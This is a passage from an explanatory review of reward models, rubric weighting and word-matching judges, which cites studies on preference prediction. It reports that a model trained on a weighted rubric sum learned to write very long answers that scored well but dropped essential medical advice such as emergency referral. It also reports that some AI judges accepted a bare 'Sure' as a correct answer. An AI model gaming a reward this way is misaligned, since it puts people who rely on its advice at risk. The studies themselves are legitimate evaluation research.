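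The weights don't carry over from one dataset to another. With length held constant, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered it by 14 points. Developers can use such a list to correct their data. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the LMArena examples that rewarded harmful compliance, safety on RewardBench 2 improved markedly without a loss in overall performance. Researchers have begun to use similar methods to explain AI judges' verdicts, as in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026).

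### When every method does about equally well

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) tests how well readable features predict persuasion. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their minds. The task is to predict which of two replies to the same post changed the poster's mind.

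A language model compared pairs drawn from 300 exchanges and described how they differed. The researchers grouped the descriptions into 29 features, such as concrete illustrations and confrontational tone, and kept the 16 that they could measure reliably. GPT-5.4 mini scored every exchange from 0 to 10 on each feature. These are the results on 800 held-out pairs:

| Method | Number of inputs | Accuracy | 95% interval |
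|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built features from earlier work | 3,205 | 63.8% | 60.4–67.0% |
| Discovered features | 16 | 62.1% | 58.9–65.5% |
| Text embeddings | 3,072 | 61.6% | 58.3–65.0% |
| Features proposed without seeing any data | 16 | 61.3% | 58.0–64.6% |
| Word count | 1 | 59.3% | 55.9–62.8% |
| AI judge asked directly | – | 56.9% | 54.2–59.9% |

Sixteen readable features predicted preferences as well as 3,072 unreadable numbers, within the margin of error. But word count alone achieved about three-quarters of the 16 features' gain over chance. Discovering features from data improved the score by less than a point over using features a language model could list from a short description of the task. The AI judge came last, perhaps because it was the only method without examples of which replies had worked on this forum.

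The intervals are wide enough that the methods could differ by several points. However, all the methods were tested on the same 800 pairs, so a paired comparison could detect smaller differences than checking whether the intervals overlap.

Scores often fall in a narrow range when human choices are hard to predict. LMSYS (2024), the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, offered $100,000 in prizes for predicting its users' votes, with more than 55,000 conversations as training data. For each conversation, contestants gave the probabilities that the first response would win, that the second would win, and that the two would tie. They were scored by log loss, the same average negative logarithm that reward-model training minimizes, so lower is better. Always giving each outcome a probability of one third would score ln 3, or 1.099.

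Three contestant pages on clist.by, an unofficial tracker, show log losses of 1.00 at rank 119, 1.02 at rank 101, and 1.09 at rank 1,231. The ranks are only approximate, since the loss at rank 101 is higher than the loss at rank 119. A log loss of 1.00 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual outcomes was e^(−1.00), or 37%, compared with 33% for the uniform guess. A loss of 1.09 is hardly better than the uniform guess.

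These are not the winning scores, and the tracker does not record what methods the contestants used. Golubev, who finished 33rd, reports in *Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions* that the winning team trained models with about 70 billion parameters and transferred their predictions to a smaller one. But if good entries improve so little on a uniform guess, a list of features can score close to a large model without capturing the same information. A small gap in accuracy is stronger evidence that the two capture the same information where the human ceiling is high.

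### Simple weights are not simple features

In nearly all of these studies, a person can read the weights but could not reproduce the feature scores without a language model. Judging whether a response is truthful takes knowledge of the subject, unlike counting its words. A regression on GPT-4's labels is therefore not a simple baseline, although it shows that the weighting can be simple once a capable model has scored the features.

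A feature's name can also hide the scorer's biases. If GPT-4 tended to rate longer responses as more truthful, the weight on truthfulness would partly reward length, and nobody could tell from the list of weights. A name may even suggest the opposite of what a high score means. In the Flan-T5 version of Go and colleagues' model, the feature with the largest weight, which is positive, is called "fail-to-consider-context". The scale probably runs opposite to the name, since in the GPT-3.5 version the full answer about Java scores 2.117 on this feature and "Robots" scores −0.239.

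Some newer reward models take their features from inside a language model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) has so many features that it uses GPT-4o to describe them. In *SparseRM* (2025), one of the features most useful for judging truthfulness has the description "WRONG, untrue remarks". This description is easy to read, but it doesn't specify how a person could work out the feature's value.

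### Features that a program can compute

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave ten language models four readable features as extra inputs: response length, a refusal indicator, a toxicity score from a classifier, and the similarity between prompt and response. On HH-RLHF, the best model's pairwise accuracy rose from 72% to 83%, and the other nine improved by 7 to 9 points.

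This is surprising because the four features barely differ between chosen and rejected responses. Chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a gap of about three words. Refusal rates are 72–73% in both groups, and the similarity scores overlap almost completely. Oprea and Bâra suggest that the features matter in combination. But toxicity alone raised accuracy by six points, so combinations cannot be the whole explanation.

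The averages may also hide consistent differences within pairs. Suppose the chosen response is always 1% less toxic than the rejected one, while toxicity varies widely between conversations. The two distributions would look identical, yet toxicity would predict every choice. The same could be true of length. A regression on the four features alone would have tested this, but Oprea and Bâra did not include one.

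*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses 12 features of 29,347 responses from PRISM, whose participants rated up to four models' answers to the same prompt on a scale of 1 to 100. Ten of the features are simple to compute from counts, word lists and similar rules, and the other two measure similarity with a small embedding model.

Length correlated most strongly with ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, a response one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher when the other features, the model and the display position were held constant. Ratings were also 3.69 points higher for relevance to the prompt, 1.93 points higher for lists and headings, and 2.14 points lower for refusal language.

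A linear model with these features ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly, which looks respectable next to the results with GPT-4's labels. But much of that accuracy may come from differences in how much people like each AI system, because the model was also given the system that wrote each response and the response's position on the screen. In a related analysis, those two facts alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding all 12 features raised this to only 25.6%.

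Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and can capture interactions between features, scored just 1.11 percentage points higher than the linear model. Better features would therefore probably have helped more than a more complex way of combining these ones. Several of the features were poor measures of what they were meant to measure. Chen and colleagues designed one, the density of numbers and capitalized words, to capture how factual and informative a response is. It had almost no association with how factual participants found a response, while length was more clearly associated with it.

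Later in the conversations, participants chose between two responses from the same AI system, which made prediction harder because knowing the system no longer helped. The weights from the first turn predicted the preferred response in 54.8% of 17,908 such pairs, slightly but reliably better than chance (standard error 0.4 points). The association between length and ratings also shrank, from 5.56 points to 1.84.

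Two responses from one system are often similar in quality, so a large reward model might also do poorly on these pairs. Only a test on the same pairs would show how much better it does than the short list of features. These pairs matter in practice because best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both compare responses from a single model.

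## When does adding up features with equal weights do as well as learning the weights?

The fitted models in the previous section needed preference data to estimate a weight for every feature. Psychologists found in the 1970s that estimating weights often adds little. A unit-weighted sum, which requires only knowing whether each feature counts for or against, can predict new cases about as well as a fitted model, and better when there are few cases to fit the weights on.

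Developers also choose between equal and learned weights when they combine the verdicts on a rubric's criteria. Equal weights are hard to beat by more than a few percentage points when ranking a fixed set of responses. Training a model to maximize an equally weighted sum is riskier, because the model can learn to meet the easy criteria and fail the one that matters.

### Formulas against experts

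The research began with the broader question of whether experts or formulas predict better from the same facts. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people on parole in Illinois. He gave each person an early form of unit-weighted sum by counting how many of 21 factors, such as the nature of the crime and the number of earlier offences, favoured success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than the count at predicting success but much less accurate at predicting failure, and left many cases undecided.

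The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in a 1954 book, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in essentially all of them. By 1996 Grove and Meehl had 136 studies. The formula was clearly better in 64, the experts were clearly better in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. They counted a difference as clear if it was at least as large as the difference between getting 50% and 60% of predictions right. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more.

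These studies compare formulas with people, so they don't settle whether equal weights can match fitted ones. Fitted linear models did best in this collection, and unweighted sums of raw scores did less well. One likely reason is that raw scores have different scales. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, considers two applicants to graduate school, one with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers gives 753.3 and 683.7, so the grades barely affect the totals. Dawes therefore insists on standardizing the scores before adding them.

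### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) showed that part of the experts' problem was inconsistency. In its data, 29 clinical psychologists had used personality test results to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear model to each psychologist's ratings, using the test's 11 scales as features. The models had no access to the patients' diagnoses, yet their predictions correlated 0.31 with the diagnoses on average, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists' ratings.

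The explanation fits in two lines:

model's correlation = G × Re

judge's correlation = G × Re × Rs + a nonlinear part

Re is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best linear formula (0.46). G measures how closely the linear model of the psychologist's ratings agrees with that formula (0.68), and Rs measures how closely the ratings follow that model (0.77). The model's correlation with the diagnoses is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's correlation is 0.31 × 0.77, or 0.24, plus about 0.04 for real patterns that a linear model misses. Boredom and fatigue lower Rs but don't affect a formula.

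Averaging several judges also removes random error. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, slightly higher than 0.33 for a model of that average.

A much simpler formula, which adds three of the test's scales and subtracts two others with equal weights, beat them all with a correlation of 0.44. The most accurate psychologist reached 0.39, and the best possible weights for all 11 scales reached 0.46. Goldberg had already identified the right five scales when deriving the formula in an earlier study.

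Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. He cites a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings were almost uncorrelated with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the coded features did predict survival. The same reasoning supports rubrics, which leave the combining to a formula.

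### Dawes's five comparisons

Dawes calls a linear model "proper" if a statistical procedure has chosen its weights to give the best predictions, and "improper" otherwise. Equal weights are improper, and so are random ones. These are the correlations between prediction and outcome in five datasets:

| Prediction | Experts | Models of experts | Random weights, right signs | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
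|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

A fair comparison tests equal and fitted weights on new cases, because fitted weights always look better on the cases used to fit them. The table has only three independent comparisons like this. The two rows on grades count as one because they use the same students and differ only in the judges, and the ellipse task, which was artificial, has no result for new cases. Equal weights did better by 0.03 for grades and 0.10 for faculty ratings, and worse by 0.12 for psychiatric diagnosis.

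The amount of data probably explains much of this. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per feature to beat equal ones. The grades data had 90 students and 10 features, which is well below that. The faculty ratings covered 111 students with 3 features, but only half were available for fitting, or about 18 per feature. The psychiatric data had 861 patients and 11 features, which is plenty.

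The first row also shows how much the choice of features matters. Equal weights on all 11 scales gave 0.34, but Goldberg's five scales gave 0.44 on the same patients, closing most of the gap to the fitted weights.

For the random-weights column, Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each dataset, fixing only the signs. On average, these did about as well as the models of the experts, or better, in four of the five rows. This suggests that the models had mostly captured from the experts whether each feature should raise or lower the prediction.

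### Why equal weights lose so little

The correlation between the sum of standardized features and quality depends on the number of features k, each feature's correlation with quality (r₁ to rₖ), and the average correlation between features, r̄.

correlation of the sum = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / √(k + k(k − 1) × r̄)

Suppose three features correlate 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 with quality, and 0.3 with each other. Their sum correlates 0.9 / √4.8, or 0.41, with quality. The best possible weights are about 0.33, 0.19 and 0.04, so the first feature should count about seven times as much as the third. Yet these weights raise the correlation only to 0.44. If the scores and quality follow a normal distribution, equal weights give the correct ranking for 63.5% of random pairs, and the best weights for 64.7%.

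The two sets of weights do about equally well because they produce similar scores, which correlate 0.92 in this example. When features tend to rise and fall together, it matters less which of them gets the most weight. For example, X + 2Y correlates 0.80 with 2X + Y if features X and Y are uncorrelated, and 0.89 if they correlate 0.3. Decision researchers call this a "flat maximum" because weights near the best ones give almost the same predictions.

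In practice, nobody knows the best weights. Estimated weights contain sampling error, and a rough formula for their squared correlation with quality on new cases is

R⁴ / (R² + (k − 1)(1 − R²) / n)

where R is the correlation with the best weights and n is the number of cases used for fitting. In the example, 30 cases give a correlation of about 0.39, which is worse than equal weights. The two are level at about 50 cases, or 16 to 17 per feature, in line with Dawes's rule. With 200 cases, the fitted weights come within 0.01 of the best possible result.

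In this example, the first feature alone has a correlation of 0.40, so adding the other two with equal weights gains almost nothing. A unit-weighted sum should therefore be compared with its best single feature as well as with fitted weights.

### When equal weights fail

Small changes to the example can make equal weights much worse:

| Change to the example | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
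| None | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Weakest feature has the wrong sign | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Strongest feature has the wrong sign | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Weakest feature appears three times | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Strongest feature correlates 0.8 with quality, not 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

It can be hard to know whether a feature should count for or against an AI response. Longer responses are rated higher in some datasets and lower in others, so an equal-weight sum that includes length can work on one dataset and do worse than chance on another.

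Equal weights work poorly when features repeat, because a property that appears under three names is counted three times. They also work poorly when one feature is decisive, because the weaker features dilute it.

An equal-weighted sum can work well even when features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. The value of Dawes's ellipses came from multiplying pairs of features, but an equal-weighted sum still correlated 0.97 with it because more of any feature always meant a higher value. Sums fail when more of a feature raises the value in some cases and lowers it in others. For example, detail improves a correct answer but can make a wrong one more misleading.

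Equal weights lose their main advantage when data are plentiful. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature and concludes that equal weights can do better than learned weights when the error in estimating the weights exceeds the true differences in the features' importance. That is unlikely with large preference datasets. The regression on 23 features in the previous section had 15,000 pairs, or about 650 per feature.

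Developers often write new rubric criteria for every prompt, so there may be no labelled examples for estimating a given criterion's weight.

### Equal, official and learned rubric weights

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, compare three ways of weighting a rubric. Their test data, PointRubric, has groups of responses to the same prompt and a list of criteria for each prompt. The official weights are 3 for "hard" criteria and 1 for "soft" ones. The learned weights come from a small neural network that reads the judge's scores and the types of criteria. The researchers trained it on 417 labelled groups. This table gives the share of test groups that each method ranked in exactly the right order:

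| Form of the judge's scores | Mistral-7B: equal | Official | Learned | Qwen3.6-27B: equal | Official | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 75.8% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 81.6% | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| Yes or no | 30.7% | 32.1% | 32.8% | 56.8% | 58.5% | 62.0% |
| Probability of yes | 74.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 81.4% | 80.4% | 82.0% |
| Comparison with other responses | 70.6% | 70.3% | 72.2% | 78.7% | 79.1% | 79.1% |
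| Raw score with extremes clipped | 80.2% | 79.9% | 81.7% | 81.0% | 81.4% | 82.9% |

The official weights did better than equal weights in four of the ten settings, worse in four and the same in two. This is a poor result, because the correct ranking in this test is based on the official weights, so a judge that made no mistakes would get every group right with them. But a weight of 3 triples the effect of a judge's mistake on a hard criterion, which may be why the official weights didn't help.

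Learned weights did better than equal weights in nine of the ten settings and 0.19 points worse in the other, but the median gain was only one point. Judging by the percentages, there were about 520 test groups, so if two methods disagreed on 5% of them, the standard error of the difference would be about one point. All ten settings use the same groups, so nine wins out of ten are weaker evidence than they would be if each setting had its own test groups.

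Other choices mattered more than the weights. With Mistral-7B as the judge and equal weights, clipping extreme scores raised the result by 4.4 points, and switching to the larger judge raised it by 5.8. Reducing the scores to yes or no lowered the result by far the most, partly because it produces many ties.

Fan and colleagues also explain why equal weights don't give criteria equal influence. Their raw score is the log of the ratio between the judge's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no". For Mistral-7B, responses that met a criterion scored 22 points higher on average than those that didn't, but this gap had a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria. With equal weights, a criterion with a gap of 31 has more than twice the influence of one with a gap of 13.

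Rescaling the scores so that every gap between good and bad responses is the same size made the ranking worse. On the PointRubric training data, it lowered the share of correctly ranked groups from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the rescaling used the true labels. The gap is small where the judge can barely tell good responses from bad ones, and widening it also amplifies the noise. Dawes's advice to standardize first therefore needs care when the features are an AI judge's scores.

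### Better weights or better criteria

How scores were combined also made little difference in Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), *From Structure to Validity*. They kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and combined the verdicts in four ways, with and without a hierarchy and with and without an adjustment for correlated criteria. Accuracy ranged from 72.2% to 73.2% with one judge and from 71.3% to 73.3% with another. By contrast, compared with criteria that a model wrote from the question alone, their method of writing criteria improved accuracy by 3.7 to 7.0 points on five of six benchmarks and lowered it slightly on the sixth.

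This is weaker support for equal weights than it may appear, because none of the four methods uses them. Even the simplest one has a language model score each criterion's importance from 1 to 5 and uses those scores as weights.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) do include equal weights in *Not All Criteria Matter*, and argue against them. In one example, a user asks for the capital of France. One response correctly says Paris, and the other gives a wrong answer but has a heading and a friendly closing. The wrong answer scores higher because the style criteria together outweigh the one for correctness. In another, a response gets credit three times for a single recommendation because three criteria overlap.

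To avoid this, their method asks a language model which of two criteria matters more, for every pair and in both orders. If the model picks the same criterion in both orders, that criterion's target weight is a fixed multiple of the other's. The method then uses the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios to calculate one set of weights that fits the ratios as a whole. A rubric with 10 criteria takes 90 questions, or more if the answers contradict one another.

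Across six benchmarks, this method was 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more accurate than equal weights, with an average gain of 2.6. The headline figure of 5.79% is the 4.2-point gain expressed as a relative improvement. Asking a language model to assign all the weights directly gained only 0.2 points over equal weights on average, and did worse than them on two benchmarks.

A third method ignores importance and only reduces the weight of criteria whose results are correlated. It gained 1.7 points on average, so double counting may explain much of the weakness of equal weights on these benchmarks. A developer could reduce the double counting by deleting overlapping criteria.

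Yang and colleagues tested eight weighting methods, including these three, and the methods beat equal weights in 45 of 48 comparisons. This is good evidence that weighting can help, although the gains are small. Their own method also had an advantage because they chose two of its settings separately for each benchmark, while equal weights have no settings.

### How easy criteria make up for a failed essential one

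In any weighted sum, a response can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others, which is called compensation. Suppose a rubric for a question about a baby's fever has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is to say clearly when to seek urgent care. A response that meets this criterion and four others scores 5 out of 10, while one that fails it but meets eight others scores 8.

Giving the essential criterion a weight of 3 doesn't help, because the response that fails it still wins, 8 to 7. To guarantee that no response can win without meeting it, its weight must exceed those of the other nine criteria combined. A weight that large effectively makes the criterion a veto, so it would be simpler to reject any response that fails it.

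Letting other criteria make up for a missing essential point does limited harm when the responses already exist, because responses that miss the essential point often have other faults too. Training weakens this link because it rewards the model for any criterion it can meet, so the model can learn to produce responses that score well without the essential point.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions, with a weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward. They then measured the model's coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

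| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, shorter responses | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

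Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. An AI judge did the scoring, but two AI judges that were given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers, in 66% and 94% of pairs.

The researchers could see the incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

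Giving criteria different weights did not help, but putting them in all-or-nothing groups did. A response gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. For example, a group might have three criteria, each with a weight of 1, where the model always meets the two easy ones but meets the essential one 10% of the time. If the criteria were simply summed, meeting any one of them would add 1 to the score. In the group, meeting the essential criterion adds 3, because it secures the credit for all three. Meeting an easy one adds 0.3 on average, because it affects the score only in the 10% of cases where the response also meets the essential one.

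Grouping the criteria, without rewording any of them, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Asking the judge for one overall score did at least as well. Psychology studies found instead that formulas beat overall impressions, but the cases in those studies weren't being trained to score well on the formula.

None of the alternatives restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. A response can still make up for a low score in one group with a high score in another. Even the best-performing reward produced answers about three times as long as the untrained model's.

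The effect of a weighted sum also depends on the subject. Appropriateness fell by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. Yang and colleagues also found that training on equal-weighted rubrics improved three small models on general chat prompts. Their own weights usually improved the models further. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 30.1% before training, 33.8% with equal weights and 37.7% with their weights.

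### When to compare a new weighting scheme with equal weights

Anyone who claims that a weighting scheme improves a rubric should also report the result with equal weights. This takes almost no extra work, because the judge's verdicts already exist and only the final sum changes. The comparison should use the same criteria and verdicts for both schemes, on prompts that weren't used to choose the weights. Comparing a new scheme only with other weighting schemes is not enough, because all of them might do no better than equal weights.

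Comparing against equal weights matters most when there are fewer than about 20 labelled cases per weight, or when the weights come from an expert's or a language model's opinion of what is important. Neither the official weights in PointRubric nor the weights that a language model assigned directly reliably beat equal weights, though both look more sensible.

If one criterion is essential, beating equal weights is too easy a test, so a new weighting scheme should also beat a rule that rejects any response failing that criterion and weights the other criteria equally. If the scheme is meant for training, the test should compare a model trained with it to one trained on the equal-weighted sum, scoring both on criteria that neither reward included.

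## When do word matching and fixed rules hold up against a learned judge?

In the previous section's rubric examples, a language model decided whether a response met each criterion. A fixed rule can do this too, for example by counting the words a response shares with a reference answer.

How well word matching and fixed rules hold up depends mainly on the information available to them. With good reference answers, word matching can come within a few percentage points of a large reward model at predicting people's preferences. It does much worse when the answers are long and have similar content. Rules that don't use a reference answer are the least reliable, unless a capable model writes the rules for each question.

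### How BLEU scores a response

BLEU, the word-matching score from machine translation, dates from 2002. Its formula is:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the response's single words that appear in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the shares for sequences of two, three and four words. BP is a brevity penalty, equal to 1 if the response is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where c and r are the lengths of the response and the reference.

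Suppose the reference is "The bridge opened to traffic in March 1932":

| Response | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened to traffic in 1932 | 7/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| The bridge opened to traffic in March 1923 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Cars first crossed it in spring 1932 | 2/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0.87 | 0 |

The response with the wrong year scores highest, because one wrong word at the end changes few of its word sequences. The paraphrase is true but scores zero, because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference. Software often adds a small amount to zero counts, which would raise the paraphrase's score slightly. With several references, BLEU counts a sequence as a match if it appears in any of them, so a paraphrase has more chances to match.

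### BLEU against reward models

Given these faults, BLEU does surprisingly well at predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tested it on 889 pairs from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties. They had newer language models answer the same prompts, used those answers as references, and picked the response with the higher BLEU score. They compared this with a length rule and two reward models that ranked 4th and 11th on RewardBench:

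| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 77.6% |

With five references, BLEU closes about three-quarters of the gap between the length rule and the larger reward model. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the remaining 3.4-point gap could be partly due to chance. The introduction to *BLEUBERI* gives a lower figure for the larger reward model, 75.6%, which would narrow the gap further.

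The quality of the references matters more than their number. Using five good references instead of one added at most two points, while a reference from a very weak model made BLEU less accurate than the length rule. Reference length also matters. Gemini's references were about 4.5 times as long as the responses, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's, and Chang and colleagues suspect that so much unmatched text obscures the useful matches.

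In one of the paper's examples, a user asked whether some financial advice was fraudulent and wanted the answer in JSON, a structured format. Both responses correctly called the advice fraudulent, but only one used JSON. Because the reference also used JSON, BLEU gave that response 8.7 out of 100 and the other 2.7. BLEU doesn't take the prompt as input, but a reference that follows the instructions contains some of the same information. A reference helps less in mathematics, where two correct answers can look quite different, and BLEU did poorly there.

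Like the studies where GPT-4 scored the features, this method relied heavily on a capable model, which wrote the references. The best references came from much stronger models than the 2023 systems that produced the Chatbot Arena responses. It would have been useful to also ask Claude to choose between the two responses directly. If its choices scored far above 74%, then having it write a reference and counting words would discard much of the information it could use to judge the responses.

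BLEU also seems to make different mistakes from the reward models. Averaging its standardized score with a reward model's gave higher agreement than either score alone, even with a single reference from Claude. Anyone who already has references could therefore use BLEU to improve a reward model as well as to check it.

### Training a model on BLEU

Chang and colleagues also tested BLEU as a training signal by using it as the reward for training three small language models. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The 5,000 prompts came from an existing dataset and had one reference each. People had written nearly half of the references in the pool the prompts came from.

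The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Imitating the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitating the references, as many steps as BLEU | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

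BLEU did slightly worse than the reward model for both Qwen models and slightly better for Llama. A random reward barely improved the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so running the algorithm does not by itself explain the improvement.

But the last row suggests that most of the value came from the references. Training a model to imitate them directly for the same number of steps beat BLEU on both Qwen models and matched it on Llama. The reward model had no access to the references, so comparing it with BLEU also compares having good answers with not having them. For a developer with good references, plain imitation is worth trying before using BLEU as a reward.

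Results with BLEU also depended on the choice of data. In runs with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.3 on the prompts where its initial BLEU scores were lowest, compared with 40.7 on random prompts. References from Gemini barely helped, giving 34.6. They averaged 670 tokens, but the training setup cut responses off at 512, so the model could rarely match their length.

People also compared the outputs, but this evidence is weak. Two of the paper's co-authors each judged 120 pairs of responses from the two Qwen2.5-7B models, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of pairs. These figures include ties, so the second co-author preferred the reward-model version in 47.5% of pairs and may have preferred it more often than the BLEU-trained one.

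### Marking answers and ranking models

Short factual questions suit word matching better, because a correct answer usually has to contain a particular name or date. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave nine language models 400 trivia questions and compared human marks with those from AI judges and from a rule called "contains", which accepts a response if any listed reference answer appears in it word for word.

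They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which resembles Cohen's kappa but also penalizes a marker for being stricter or more lenient overall. Human markers reached 0.96 against their own majority view and GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.87, while the "contains" rule managed only 0.64. Yet the rule ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.98 for GPT-4 Turbo. The percentages of answers marked correct show how both results can be true:

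| Model that answered | People | "Contains" rule | GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 70.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 83.8 | 68.0 | 82.5 |
| Llama-2 13B | 72.8 | 60.0 | 71.5 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 72.3 | 59.5 | 73.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.8 | 57.3 | 69.8 |
| Llama-2 7B | 62.5 | 50.8 | 60.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 60.8 | 44.0 | 56.5 |
| Llama-2 13B Chat | 56.5 | 46.3 | 59.0 |
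| Llama-2 7B Chat | 56.0 | 39.0 | 54.5 |

The rule scored every model 10 to 22 points too low, presumably because it missed correct answers that were worded differently. This makes it a poor measure of how many questions a model got right. But it lowered all the scores by roughly similar amounts, so only one neighbouring pair in the ranking changed places. GPT-4 Turbo's scores were within about four points of the human ones, yet it put two neighbouring pairs in the wrong order.

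The ranking was less secure than a correlation of 0.99 suggests. The rule lowered the score of the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, the most, which cut its lead over Llama-2 70B from almost eight points to two. A slightly larger penalty would have wrongly put Llama-2 70B first.

Exact matching is a stricter rule, and its penalty depends on a model's style. It accepts a response only if it consists of the reference answer and nothing else, so it rejects "The answer is Paris" when the reference is "Paris". Llama-2 13B Chat got 0.25% under this rule, although people marked 56.5% of its answers correct. The rank correlation with human judgments fell to 0.67. A crude rule can therefore rank systems well only if its mistakes affect them about equally, and evaluators should check this on a sample of human marks from each system.

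The "contains" rule has one advantage over a weak judge in that its mistakes are easy to predict. Thakur and colleagues also submitted the word "Sure" as the answer to every question. Some AI judges, notably Llama-2 70B, marked many of these answers correct. A word-matching rule would reject them unless "sure" was part of a reference answer.

### Long answers

Word matching is much less useful when both answers are long and on topic. *LFQA-E*, a benchmark by Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026), has 7,323 comparisons between paragraph-length answers. Most are in English, from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, and the rest are in Chinese, from exam questions. Each question has an expert-checked reference. Annotators picked out the reference's key points and chose the answer that covered them better, or declared a tie.

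The researchers made the comparisons hard on purpose. They paired human answers with similar votes or exam marks, and took the AI answers from two models of similar ability. These are the accuracies without tied pairs, since the scoring rules and reward models almost never produce a tie:

| Method | English | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
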